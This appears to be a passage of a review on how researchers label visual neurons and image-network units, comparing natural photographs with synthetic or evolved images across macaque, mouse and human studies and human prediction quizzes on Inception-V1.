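Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, built twins of macaque neurons, using data from 453 in the primary visual cortex (V1) and 394 in V4, a later area whose neurons respond to curves, textures and colours. The V1 data came from an earlier study, and two monkeys were recorded for each area. The monkeys kept their eyes on a small spot while ImageNet photographs appeared in runs of 15, for 120 milliseconds each. Most photographs appeared only once, but a test set of 75 appeared 20 to 50 times each so that the researchers could average out much of the random variation in the responses.

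A twin has a core, shared by many neurons, that converts an image into a map of features. It also has a readout for each neuron, which picks a position on the map and weights the features there. Both cores came from networks already trained to classify photographs. Karantzas and colleagues retrained the V1 core on the recordings, but left the V4 core as it was and fitted only the readouts. Training minimises the Poisson loss, which is the sum over all training images of

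r̂ − r log r̂,

where r is the recorded spike count and r̂ is the prediction. For any one image, this is smallest when r̂ equals r.

Karantzas and colleagues then checked the twin on a test set held out from training, and kept a neuron if the predictions had a correlation above 0.4 with its average responses. That left 443 of the V1 neurons (98%) but only 205 of the V4 neurons (52%), so the V4 results describe only about half of the recorded cells. V4 neurons have more complex preferences, and the model ignored the outer parts of the pictures and the order in which they appeared. The threshold is also fairly lenient, since a correlation of 0.4 accounts for just 16% of the variance in a neuron's average responses.

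Once the twin, g, is good enough, there are two ways to look for the image that excites the neuron most:

x_nat = arg max g(x), over a collection of photographs,

x_syn = arg max g(x), over all possible images.

The researchers searched for the best natural images by running all 1.28 million photographs through the twin and sorting them by predicted response. They made the synthetic images by running activation maximisation on the twin for 256 steps. They scaled every image to the same contrast energy, the sum of its squared pixel values, so that a photograph could not get a high predicted response just by having strong contrast. The images are still not perfectly comparable, because some patterns have more effective contrast for a neuron than others with the same energy.

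In the V4 search, each synthetic image also had to match the average balance of coarse and fine patterns in 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and the optimisation could change only how those patterns lined up.

### Similar features from both searches

In V1, the best natural and best synthetic images both showed edges and stripes at particular angles. In V4, both showed more elaborate features, including curved outlines, textures, colour combinations, eye-like shapes and branches. The researchers compared the images by eye and did not measure their overlap, so the two methods agree only on the kind of feature a neuron prefers.

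An image might excite only the twin that produced it, so Karantzas and colleagues trained separate evaluator models to check. The V1 evaluator had the same design as the original twin but different starting weights, while the V4 evaluator had a different design and was trained from scratch on the neural data. The researchers compared the evaluators' predicted responses to the synthetic and natural images with those to 200,000 other images of the same size and contrast. Both kinds of image consistently ranked near the top.

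Searching natural images and searching synthetic ones would therefore give much the same label, if the label only has to name the feature that most excites one of these neurons.

### Images that suppress a neuron

Both searches can also be reversed to find the images that produce the weakest responses. This reveals little about a sparse neuron, which is nearly silent most of the time, because a great many images produce almost the same minimal response. Other neurons, which Karantzas and colleagues called non-sparse, fire steadily even when the screen is grey, so an image can lower their firing rate as well as raise it. They separated the two groups by the skewness of the predicted responses, which is high when a few images produce much stronger responses than the rest. The neurons formed a continuum, so the cut-off of 2 was chosen for convenience.

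The least activating images of a non-sparse neuron were about as similar to one another as its most activating images. The researchers measured similarity with DreamSim, a network tuned to match human judgements of how alike two pictures look. In V1, the least activating images could differ from the most activating ones in angle, fineness and texture, sometimes all at once. Simulations of the classic cell types did not reproduce this. A simulated simple cell responded least to its preferred stripes with the light and dark parts shifted, and the least activating images for a simulated complex cell had no common feature.

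The recordings support the idea that particular images suppress these neurons. For each neuron, Karantzas and colleagues took the test photograph with the lowest predicted response and checked the recorded response. Non-sparse neurons had generally fired below their baseline rate. In sparse neurons, the recorded response could rank almost anywhere. Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, also found neurons in primate visual cortex with both preferred and "anti-preferred" natural images. Neither group found a consistent relationship between a neuron's preferred and anti-preferred images, so researchers can't infer what suppresses a neuron from what excites it.

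To measure how much the least activating images add to a label, Karantzas and colleagues computed the DreamSim similarity of each of 200,000 computer-rendered scenes to a neuron's most and least activating images. They then fitted a linear model that predicted the neuron's response from these two similarities. On average, the model explained 23% of the variance in non-sparse V4 neurons and 13% in sparse ones. With random images in place of both extremes, the figures fell to 4% and 2%. Replacing only the least activating image made the fit worse for non-sparse neurons but hardly changed it for sparse ones.

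A label for a non-sparse neuron should therefore include what suppresses it. But even with both extremes, the linear model left 77% of the variance unexplained, and it was fitted to the twin's predicted responses rather than to recordings. DreamSim may account for some of the unexplained variance. Although the V1 twins were more accurate, the model explained less in V1 than in V4, probably because DreamSim does not represent simple features such as edges very well.

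### From one monkey to another

Karantzas and colleagues also tested whether the images that produced extreme responses in one monkey would do so in the other. They took the 15 most and 15 least activating images for each neuron in the first monkey and ranked them by the responses the twins predicted for neurons in the second. The most activating images often produced strong responses in the second monkey's neurons too. The least activating images excited some of these neurons and suppressed others, with fewer responses in between. Random photographs were spread evenly through the ranking.

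These results show that images transfer between the monkeys, but not that labels do. The researchers did not match individual neurons across animals, so a label that fits a neuron in one monkey need not fit any particular neuron in the other. The two animals seem to share a set of features that excite some neurons and suppress others. The models may account for part of this, because the readouts for both monkeys' V4 neurons used the same fixed core. An image that activates some of the core's features very strongly could produce extreme predictions for many neurons at once.

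Karantzas and colleagues found the same general pattern in three visual areas of the mouse. They say the study's main limitation is its reliance on predicted responses. They checked these directly against recordings only for the test photographs, so they cite earlier experiments as evidence that synthetic images work in a living brain.

### Testing the images in living mice

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) carried out one of these experiments in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*. An inception loop goes from the brain to a model and back. On the first day, they recorded more than 2,000 V1 neurons in each of five awake mice while the animals saw 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times each. Overnight, they trained a twin and optimised an image for each of 150 neurons per mouse, chosen because they responded reliably and were fairly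 easy to predict. Over the following days, they showed these images to the same neurons, with brightness and contrast matched.

They compared each optimised image with several alternatives. One was the neuron's linear filter, shown as a picture. Another was the best Gabor pattern, a patch of stripes that fades at the edges, which is the textbook stimulus for V1. A third was the best natural patch from a new set of 5,000 photographs, masked to the size and position of the optimised image. They also showed the same photograph without the mask.

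| Alternative | Neurons tested | Optimised image gave the stronger response | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear filter | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best natural patch | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Same photograph, unmasked | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The optimised images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, and the best natural patches looked very similar. Both searches therefore gave evidence against the textbook label of "striped patch". The natural patches drove the neurons less strongly. This may be partly because the collection was small, since on average only 0.04% of the photographs, or two in 5,000, reached three quarters of the predicted response to the optimised image. *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019) reports using synthetic images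 to push neural activity in V4 beyond its naturally occurring levels.

However, a stronger response doesn't make an image a better label. Walker and colleagues used each optimised image as a filter and found that it predicted the neuron's responses less accurately than the linear filter did, even though the linear filter excited the neuron less.

### Twenty images for one neuron

One optimised image also can't show how much the image could change without weakening the response. A complex cell responds to a striped pattern wherever the light and dark stripes fall, but its best image shows them in only one position, just as a simple cell's does.

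Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, dealt with this by making 20 "varied exciting inputs" for each neuron. The images had to be as different from one another as possible, pixel by pixel, while each produced at least 85% of the response the twin predicted for the best image. For simulated cells, the method correctly produced 20 nearly identical images for a simple cell and stripes in different positions for a complex cell.

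Many mouse V1 neurons fitted neither type. One part of the receptive field needed a fixed pattern, while another responded to almost any crop from a particular texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. A researcher with only the best image would see a patch of texture next to a different patch, but could not tell that other crops of the texture would also work.

The researchers then showed the images to eight mice and recorded the responses of 500 neurons. On average, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the best image, slightly below the twin's prediction of 85%. They produced stronger responses than images that were closer to the best image but differed from it in other ways. In a separate comparison, random alterations of the best image produced 55% of the response to the varied images, and similar natural patches produced 63%.

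The bipartite label can be tested because it specifies which part of the image must stay fixed and which can vary. Ding and colleagues built new images that kept the fixed part of the best image and filled the rest with random crops of a texture they had optimised for the neuron. These images produced 86% of the response to the original varied images. When the texture filled the whole receptive field, as if no part were fixed, the response fell to 31%.

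This would have been hard to discover with natural images. Ding and colleagues screened more than 41 million crops from photographs, and only 0.006% reached 85% of the predicted response to the best image. 37% of the neurons had more than 20 such crops. These crops resembled the varied images but were less diverse, so a label based on them would probably have understated how much the image could change and still excite the neuron.

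Natural images helped to show what the two parts might be for. Ding and colleagues screened over a million crops from photographs of birds in which people had outlined each bird. In the crops that excited a neuron most, the border between its fixed and variable parts matched the edge of the bird better than in random crops, so the neurons may help to detect object boundaries. The researchers then made artificial images by replacing the birds and their backgrounds with stripes. Differences in how fine the stripes were mattered more than differences in their angle.

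### Optimising without natural constraints

Karantzas and colleagues kept their V4 images close to the statistics of photographs, but Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, chose not to do this for the human brain. Using brain scans from people looking at photographs of everyday scenes, they trained a network from scratch to predict activity in each of four regions associated with faces, bodies, written words and places. Their units were voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons.

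Khosla and Wehbe optimised an image for each voxel without requiring it to look natural, because a constraint learned from photographs can add things that don't increase the model's response. They accepted that the images would be harder to recognise as a result. In an earlier study, Gu and colleagues used a generative network trained on photographs to find images for the face region, and many of them contained dogs. Khosla and Wehbe suggest that the dogs could have come from ImageNet, which has 120 categories for dog breeds and none specifically for people.

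Without the constraint to look natural, the synthetic images for the face region had overlapping large and small circles, arranged somewhat like a face. Those for the body region had long curved shapes, those for the word region had strokes like parts of letters, and those for the place region had window-like rectangles. Khosla and Wehbe also labelled the voxels with Network Dissection, using a separate collection of photographs. The top labels were "head", "person", "signboard" and "window", which fit the synthetic images well. Similar features can therefore appear in both searches even without the constraint.

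The synthetic images are vague, though. A researcher who knows which region a voxel is in can easily see a face in a set of circles, but one who doesn't might label the voxel "rings". When Khosla and Wehbe added constraints from generative networks, the images became easier to understand and showed the same broad preferences. They argue that both kinds of image are useful.

Optimised images may also fail to distinguish neighbouring regions. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports five images for each of seven human visual regions, optimised on TRIBE v2, a model of brain activity. The patterns became larger and more organised from V1 to V4, but the V1 and V2 patterns could not always be told apart.

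### How much of the agreement is built in

Both searches maximise the same function, g. If g is wrong about the neuron, the best photograph and the best synthetic image can agree and both be misleading. This is a particular risk when the twin was trained only on photographs. Olah and colleagues argued that optimisation separates causes from things that merely occur alongside them, but their argument was about optimising the unit itself. Here the optimisation runs on a model of the unit, and that model may not separate the two.

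Suppose a neuron responds only to snow, so that f = a, where a is the amount of snow in the image. In the training photographs, the amount of husky, b, always equals a. Any twin of the form g = w₁a + w₂b with w₁ + w₂ = 1 then predicts every photograph perfectly. If training favours small weights, as it often does, the result is

g = 0.5a + 0.5b.

Under the limit a² + b² = 1, the best synthetic image for this twin is half snow and half husky, with a = b = 0.71. The best photograph also contains both. A second twin trained in the same way will give the same result, and the living neuron's response to the synthetic image will match the predicted 0.71. The neuron would respond more strongly to snow alone, at 1, but the twin predicts only 0.5, so nobody would think to try it.

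Independent evaluator models are still useful. If the weights depended partly on chance, two models trained on the same photographs would attribute the response to snow and husky in different proportions, and an image made for one would often produce a weaker response than expected in the other. But evaluators can't detect an error that comes from the photographs, because every model trained on them shares it.

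In the V4 experiment of Karantzas and colleagues, the twin's core had trained on ImageNet, and most of the images the monkeys saw came from it. The researchers also screened ImageNet for the best natural images and matched the synthetic images to its average balance of coarse and fine patterns. These choices could explain some of the agreement between the two searches, but the features also agreed in V1, where the synthetic images were not matched to a set balance of patterns.

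Given other experiments, the features in the optimised images are unlikely to come only from the twins. *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification* (2024) reports that optimised images for 28 model neurons in V1 were consistent with the neurons' preferences among artificial stimuli.

Ding and colleagues tested the two parts of an image separately in living mice. Replacing the fixed part with random natural patches cut the response to 55%, and replacing the texture with one made for another neuron cut it to 74%. If one part had been included only because it usually accompanied the other, replacing it should have made little difference.

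In three more mice, they also compared a twin trained on still photographs with one derived from a model trained on natural and artificial movies. For a given neuron, the two twins produced similar best images and similar sets of varied images, and the images from the movie-trained model worked in the living animals. The measured diversity of a neuron's images was less stable, with a correlation of only 0.46 between the twins.

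A twin's predictions can sometimes be right even for things missing from its training photographs. When Khosla and Wehbe removed every picture containing a person and retrained the model of the face region, "head" remained by far the most common label, at 1,935 voxels, down from 2,192. The median overlap between the label and the active parts of the images fell from about 0.13 to 0.08, but the model still predicted the region's responses to photographs of people.

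That is encouraging, but pictures of people are still photographs and share many features with pictures of other things. Walker and colleagues warned that deep networks do not necessarily generalise far beyond the statistics of their training images, so they went back to the mice to test their synthetic images. The "natural" images in the mouse and monkey experiments were mostly ImageNet photographs, so these experiments compare synthetic images with photographs and do not test the strict ecological bound.

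## Face cells: a category label tested with photographs and evolved images

Researchers describe neurons in V1 and V4 by shapes, colours and textures, and photographs and synthetic images led to similar labels for these neurons. In the inferotemporal cortex, further along the visual pathway, researchers have often named neurons after categories instead. The best-known are face cells, which respond more to faces than to other objects. The label came from photographs and predicts responses to photographs fairly well, but experiments with a wider range of pictures have since cast doubt on whether these cells respond to faces as such.

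### Where the label came from

In the early 1980s, Gross and colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys that fired more to pictures of faces than to pictures of hands or of faces without eyes. Later studies found that such neurons cluster in small areas, now called face patches. To identify a face cell, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, used the index

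(r_f − r_n) / (r_f + r_n),

where r_f is the neuron's average response to faces and r_n its average response to other objects, both measured above its background firing. They counted a neuron as a face cell if the index exceeded 0.5, which means that it responded more than three times as strongly to faces as to the objects.

A high index doesn't show which property of a face makes the cell fire. Harvard Brain Science Initiative's *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces* illustrates the problem with an imaginary "tennis neuron". A neuron that responds to the category should fire to a racket and a ball but not to a lemon, even though the lemon looks more like the ball than the racket does. A neuron that responds to small, round, yellow things would fire to both the ball and the lemon.

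Photographs of faces can't show whether face cells respond to the category or to its visual features, because the two nearly always occur together. Researchers already knew that face cells respond to clocks and round fruit, but less strongly than to faces, so the cells could still be slightly imprecise face detectors. A picture that doesn't look like a face but makes the cells fire as strongly as faces do would be better evidence that they respond to visual features.

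### How XDream evolves an image

Bardon and colleagues looked for such pictures with XDream, which Xiao and Kreiman (2020) describe as a closed loop between the recorded neuron, an image generator and a genetic algorithm. The algorithm improves candidate images by selection and recombination.

The generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, the image code, into a picture. The search starts with codes that produce noise. Each picture's score is the neuron's firing rate, recorded while the monkey looks at the picture. To make the next generation, the genetic algorithm keeps the codes with the highest scores, recombines codes and adds small random changes. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes a version for artificial units in which each round had 50 codes, and the program kept the best five and recombined the other 45.

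XDream needs no digital twin, so a twin's errors can't affect its results, but it can only find images that its generator can produce. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, the generator learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activity they produced in an image classifier. It can also combine contours, spots, colours and textures into pictures that resemble no particular object, but it can't produce a realistic photograph. An evolved image might therefore look unlike a face only because the generator can't render one well. To check this, Bardon and colleagues had the generator reproduce real photographs as closely as it could.

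### What people saw in the evolved images

Bardon and colleagues' main analysis used 39 images evolved for face cells in a middle face patch, from four monkeys, and 47 evolved for neurons that did not prefer faces, from five monkeys. They left out a face patch further back in the brain, where neurons respond to a single eye rather than a whole face.

The face cells responded about as strongly to the evolved images as to faces. But one cell fired 64 spikes per second above its background rate for its evolved image, compared with 26 for human faces and 18 for monkey faces.

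Online participants then judged the pictures in six experiments, with at least 25 responses per image. In one experiment they had to click on the mouth, even if they could not see one. The table gives the entropy of their clicks, which is zero if everyone clicks in the same place and rises as the clicks spread out.

| Pictures | Spread of clicks on the "mouth" | Said there was a face | Face-likeness, from 1 to 5 |
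|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 0.9 | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the generator | 1.4 | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face cells | 2.2 | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other neurons | 2.5 | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of objects | 2.6 | 5% | 1.2 |

The generator's style explains only part of the low ratings, since most people still recognised faces that the generator had redrawn. The images evolved for face cells looked slightly more like faces than those evolved for other neurons. When people had to choose from five categories that included "face", they chose "face" for 44% of the face-cell images and 27% of the others. When they could use any word, the most common one for the face-cell images was "monkey" (14%), while "face" made up 4%.

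The evolved images may resemble animals partly because the generator was trained on ImageNet, which contains many images of dogs. In a test of visual similarity, people matched the images evolved for face cells to dogs slightly more often than to faces, but they also often matched the other evolved images to dogs.

Bardon and colleagues also had people rate how face-like 131 natural images were, ranging from ordinary objects to human faces. Face cells tended to fire more for images with higher ratings, with an average correlation of 0.44, compared with −0.07 for the other neurons. But the evolved images made face cells fire strongly despite receiving low ratings.

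### Does an evolved image refute the label?

Bardon and colleagues concluded that face cells respond to visual features that usually accompany faces, not to the category. They argued that a cell tuned to the category should respond strongly only to faces, but these cells responded just as strongly to images that people did not see as faces.

This is evidence against a strict reading of the label, on which the cell fires strongly if and only if there is a face. But "face cell" can also mean that strong firing in ordinary surroundings usually indicates a face, and a few evolved images do not refute that. XDream searches a vast number of possible images for ones that evoke strong responses, so it is good at finding exceptions, but it does not measure how often a monkey would see them. Strong firing can still be a useful sign of a face, even if "face" is an incomplete description of what makes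 the cell fire.

Results from natural scenes support the looser claim. Vinken, Sharma and Livingstone (2025), in *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses*, showed 700 varied photographs to four monkeys with electrodes in face patches. They measured selectivity by d′ (d-prime), the difference between a neuron's average responses to two groups of pictures, divided by the standard deviation of its responses within a group. The average d′ for scenes with prominent faces against scenes without faces or animals ranged from 1.46 to 3.71 across the monkeys. If responses follow bell curves of equal width, a random face scene produces a stronger response than a random comparison scene 85% of the time at a d′ of 1.46 and over 99% of the time at 3.71. The two groups would have been harder to tell apart if the comparison scenes had included animals facing away from the camera.

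The label is less useful for finer predictions. A correlation of 0.44 means that face-likeness accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in a face cell's responses to natural images. Some of the rest is random variation in firing, but some may come from features that the word "face" leaves out. In that case the label would be incomplete even for natural images, and researchers could look for the missing features without using synthetic ones.

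The study also compared monkey neurons with human ratings, and monkeys might see faces where people don't. The raters' frequent answer "monkey" makes this more plausible, although they rated photographs of real monkey faces at 3 or above, far higher than the evolved images. Bardon and colleagues also point out that groups of neurons might represent the category even if single neurons don't, and that face cells may still serve to detect faces. Finding out what the cells are for would require interfering with their activity.

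### Objects, illusory faces and exchanged eyes

Broader sets of natural pictures lead to much the same conclusion. For *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific* (2023), Vinken, Prince and colleagues recorded responses to hundreds of objects in and around macaque face patches. The strength of a neuron's response varied from object to object, and this pattern predicted how strongly the neuron preferred faces. Colour and simple shape did not explain the relationship, but features from networks trained to recognise objects in general did. The researchers criticised studying a neuron only through its most effective stimulus, which for these cells had meant showing mostly faces.

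Some objects look like faces by accident, an illusion known as pareidolia. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, showed eight macaques 100 photographs of such objects and 100 of similar objects that did not look like faces. They classed a neuron as a face cell if its d′ for real faces against objects was above 1. On average, these cells also responded more strongly to the illusory faces than to the similar objects, with a mean d′ of 0.30 in the central inferotemporal cortex and 0.53 in the anterior part. For neurons below the threshold, the means were 0.04 and 0.30.

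These preferences are modest. On the same bell-curve assumption, a d′ of 0.30 means that a random illusory face evokes a stronger response than a random control picture 58% of the time, and a d′ of 0.53 means 65%.

The preference hardly depended on how easily people saw the face. Among 200 pictures of illusory faces, human ratings explained almost none of the variation in face cells' responses in the central region and about 2% in the anterior one. A linear model combining all the recorded sites explained only 2.5% of the variation in the ratings for the central region and 6.7% for the anterior one, although the reliability of the data would have allowed 61% and 78%. This is some evidence against the idea that the population represents face-likeness as people see it, though a more complex way of combining the responses might predict the ratings better.

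Bardon and colleagues had found a clear correlation with face-likeness, but their pictures included both real faces and objects that look nothing like faces. Much of that correlation could come from the broad difference between the two groups. Sharma and colleagues' 200 pictures were all objects with illusory faces, so any correlation with the ratings had to come from smaller differences.

Sharma and colleagues then cut pictures into quarters. For an illusory face, the quarters containing the "eyes" might show only an egg yolk or a hole in a belt. Shown alone, these quarters preserved 75% of the face cells' original d′ in the central region and 78% in the anterior one, compared with 15.5% for human ratings, because people needed to see the whole arrangement. A model of each recording site, fitted only to pictures without real or illusory faces, also predicted fairly well which sites would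 prefer illusory faces.

The human brain may differ. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* (2025) reports that regions selective for face-like objects largely overlapped with those selective for faces, but responded much less strongly to the objects than to faces. The recordings do not show whether the human responses depend on separate parts or on the whole arrangement.

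Researchers can also separate the parts of real faces. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022) cut up and recombined photographs of ten monkeys. They put one monkey's eyes above another's mouth, swapped heads and bodies, and placed the animals in different scenes. The 1,350 images looked realistic. The researchers showed each one at least ten times over one to two weeks while tracking the same neurons. Of 403 neurons, 208 preferred faces.

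Most of these 208 cells responded mainly to one part. In one cell, differences between the monkeys' eyes explained 38% of the variation in firing, compared with 2% for differences between their mouths. It responded most to one monkey's eyes, whatever mouth, body or background came with them. Combinations of parts explained very little of the variation in any group of cells. In some control images, the preferred feature still drove the neurons when it filled only 0.3% of the picture.

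This experiment applies the idea of the balanced set of snow and huskies to real neurons. In nature, a monkey's eyes always come with the same mouth, so photographs of whole animals can't show which of the two a cell responds to. Waidmann and colleagues paired eyes with different mouths while keeping the pictures realistic. The experiment is less informative about whether the cells need a face. The eyes were above the mouth in every combination, so a cell that responds to eyes only in that arrangement would have given the same result as a cell that responds to eyes in any arrangement.

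### Where a face ought to be

Local features alone do not explain face cells' responses. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020), in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, moved large photographs around the screen while two monkeys kept their eyes still, so that different parts of each scene fell within the neurons' receptive fields. Neurons in the middle face patches responded to the place where a face should have been, even when a box, mask, basket or paper bag covered it.

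Something visible around the edge, such as a bit of neck, might have caused the response. Arcaro and colleagues therefore edited some photographs so that the same object appeared twice, once above a body and once elsewhere. The neurons responded more strongly to the object above the body. In further tests with isolated pictures, a body increased the response to an object, a face outline or a face-shaped patch of noise, but not to an actual face. The body seems to matter only when the presence of a face is uncertain.

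Responses to covered faces came later than responses to visible ones, becoming significantly different from responses to the rest of the scene after 119 milliseconds in one monkey and 139 in the other, compared with 92 and 97 for visible faces. The experiments used only two animals and between 7 and 15 images per comparison, but they show an effect that the usual tests with isolated objects would miss, because bodies shown on their own produced only weak responses in these cells. The label "likely place for a face" might describe a cell that responds to a bag on someone's shoulders, but "face" and "eye-like spot" do not.

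### A code that changes after 100 milliseconds

The time at which researchers measure the response can also change the label. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, recorded face cells in three macaques with sets of up to 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects. They described each picture by 60 numbers, f, taken from an image classifier, and modelled a cell's response as

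r = c · f,

a weighted sum in which the weights c describe what the cell prefers. They estimated c once from faces and once from objects. If a cell has a single fixed preference, the two estimates should agree.

When the researchers averaged over the whole response, the weights estimated from objects did not match those estimated from faces. The object weights could not predict which faces a cell would prefer, and the face weights could not predict its responses to objects. Artificial units with fixed preferences gave matching estimates in the same test, so the mismatch was not simply due to applying a model to unfamiliar pictures.

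The results differed over shorter periods. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the weights for faces and objects were similar, and both favoured the general features that separate faces from objects. At about 100 milliseconds, the weights changed for faces but not for objects. In 62% of cells in the middle patch, the preference reversed along the two main dimensions, and the cells began to respond to details that distinguish one face from another.

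In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), the psychologist Shahab Bakhtiari, who was not involved in the study, suggested that the rival theories of face cells had been describing the same neurons at different moments. Johannes Fahrenfort, another outside researcher, was less sure that the change marks a shift from detecting a face to telling faces apart.

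The switch weakens the inference from the evolved images, because that inference relied on firing rates. Shi and colleagues found that pictures of animal bodies without faces could produce stronger firing than some faces without causing the switch, while some degraded faces caused it despite weak firing. Strong firing is therefore not enough to show that a face patch processes a picture as a face. Testing whether XDream's images cause the switch would be more direct. If they don't, face cells distinguish these images from faces, but not by firing rate.

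### Choosing pictures that separate the explanations

The early experiments used too narrow a range of pictures. The problem was not that the pictures were natural, since other natural pictures later revealed much of what the label left out. When researchers compare faces with a limited range of isolated objects, the category, the eye-like parts and the usual position above a body can all predict the same responses. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) gives an example of what broader sets can reveal: a single neuron in the visual cortex may respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

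But adding more photographs is not enough. The 700 natural scenes were varied, and the face patches still responded most strongly to prominent faces. The pictures that helped choose between labels were those for which the labels predicted different responses, such as an egg yolk without the rest of the "face", or one monkey's eyes above another's mouth. Some were ordinary photographs and others were edited, but none had to produce a neuron's maximum response.

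XDream still produced the clearest exceptions, because its images drove the cells as strongly as real faces did, while illusory faces produced weaker responses. It found these exceptions without the researchers having to guess which features might matter. The natural and edited photographs then gave a better idea of what those features were. "Face" remains a good label for predicting whether one of these cells will respond strongly to an ordinary scene, but researchers cannot use it to determine which part of the face matters or how the cell will respond when a bag covers the face.

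## People predicting what image-network units respond to

Labels are easier to test on artificial networks than on living neurons because a computer can calculate a unit's exact response to every photograph in a large collection. Researchers can then ask people to predict these responses and measure how well different reference images help them do so.

Most of these quizzes date from before 2025. They tested older networks and the feature visualisations available at the time.

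### Choosing between two photographs

In Borowski and colleagues' task, participants see nine reference images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it as weakly as possible. The references are either photographs or feature visualisations made with Olah and colleagues' method. Participants then see two new photographs, pick the one they think activates the unit more, and say how confident they are before learning the right answer. Someone who guesses will be right half the time.

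The units were channels of Inception-V1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues had used. A channel's response was its average activation over the image. In the first experiment, ten people who knew such networks answered questions about 45 units. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images, but close to chance without references. When they were right, they answered about 3.7 seconds faster and felt sure more often with photographs than with synthetic images.

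The second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 units, varied the number of reference images. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues later repeated the main comparison online with a subset of the original units (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021).

| Participants | Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
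|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts | Nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| 23 experts and laypeople | Nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| The same 23 people | One strong | About 65% | 73% |
| 260 people online | Nine strong, nine weak | 65% | 84% |

Photographs helped more than synthetic images in most layers of the network, from those that respond to stripes and colours to those that respond to parts of objects. Experts and laypeople both did better with photographs, and experience made no significant difference.

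Critics had suspected that researchers publish feature visualisations only of unusually clear units. Borowski and colleagues therefore included nine units that they or Olah and colleagues had picked for clarity. People did slightly better on these than on randomly chosen units, but photographs still helped them more than feature visualisations did.

The better kind of reference image could depend on the unit. For one unit, four of the ten experts answered correctly with synthetic images, while nine did with photographs. For another, it was the other way round. Ten answers per unit are too few to conclude much about either unit, but they are a reason to look at both kinds of image before labelling a unit.

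### Photographs from the extremes

The questions may have favoured photographs. In the first experiment, the strongly activating photograph in each question was among the top 110 of a collection of 50,000, and the weakly activating one was among the bottom 20. The reference photographs came from the same two extremes, so the right answer was another picture of the same kind as the strong references.

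The synthetic references were much further from the questions, activating the units about ten times as strongly as the best photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation early, when an image's activation matched that of the photographs, but the resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly any meaningful features.

Borowski and colleagues defended their choice of questions by arguing that explanations should mainly show how units behave on natural inputs. Supporters of feature visualisation had also claimed that synthetic images show more precisely than natural ones what a unit responds to. If so, that precision should also have helped people predict responses to photographs, but it didn't.

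This is a good answer for predictive reliability, but people can also score well on the quiz with a wrong label. Someone who sees nine huskies on snow may conclude that the snow unit from the earlier example responds to huskies. If each question pairs a random snowy picture with a random picture without snow, that person will answer correctly about 99% of the time, because nearly all the snowy pictures contain a husky.

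### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann and colleagues designed a second quiz to find out whether people knew which part of a picture mattered. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square over part of it. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it left the activation as high as possible. People had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

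The researchers tested 18 units of Inception-V1, with 50 online participants in each of five groups. One group saw no references, and the others each saw nine:

- feature visualisations;
- photographs that strongly activated the unit;
- a mixture of five photographs and four feature visualisations;
- photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that activated the unit most.

Without references, people were right 60% of the time. Feature visualisations raised this to 67%, and the other three kinds of reference gave 66% to 67%. The differences between the four kinds were not significant. Two of the researchers also took the quiz and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants.

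Simple rules that didn't use the references did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy whose square hid less of the main object scored about 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area. At best, the references added about four percentage points to what someone could score with one of these rules.

### Why the two quizzes disagree

The first quiz tests whether people can predict a unit's response, and the second tests whether they know what causes it. In the second, one copy of a photograph of a husky on snow might have a square covering the snow, and the other a square covering the dog. Someone who believes that the snow unit responds to huskies will wrongly choose the copy in which the dog is visible, even though that mistaken label worked well with pairs of photographs.

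In the second quiz, photographs lost their lead over feature visualisations, but feature visualisations did not overtake them. One would expect that loss if some of the lead had depended on features that merely occur together. But feature visualisations should have done better than photographs if optimisation isolates the causes of a response, as Olah and colleagues had argued, and people can see those causes in the images.

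The covering task may have been too hard to reveal a difference. Average scores were between 60% and 67%, with error margins of three to five points, so an advantage of a few points for either kind of image could have gone undetected. Each square also covered 16% of the picture, enough to hide several features. People tended to do better when there was a larger difference in how strongly the two copies activated the unit.

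The study also measured how well pairs of people agreed in their answers, which bears on the stability of labels. It used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa never rose above about 0.40, and people who saw only feature visualisations were relatively inconsistent with one another. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people draw more consistent information from photographs because they are more used to them. If the answers reflect what people think a unit responds to, annotators would also be more likely to disagree about a unit's label when they work from synthetic images.

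### Nine networks and harder questions

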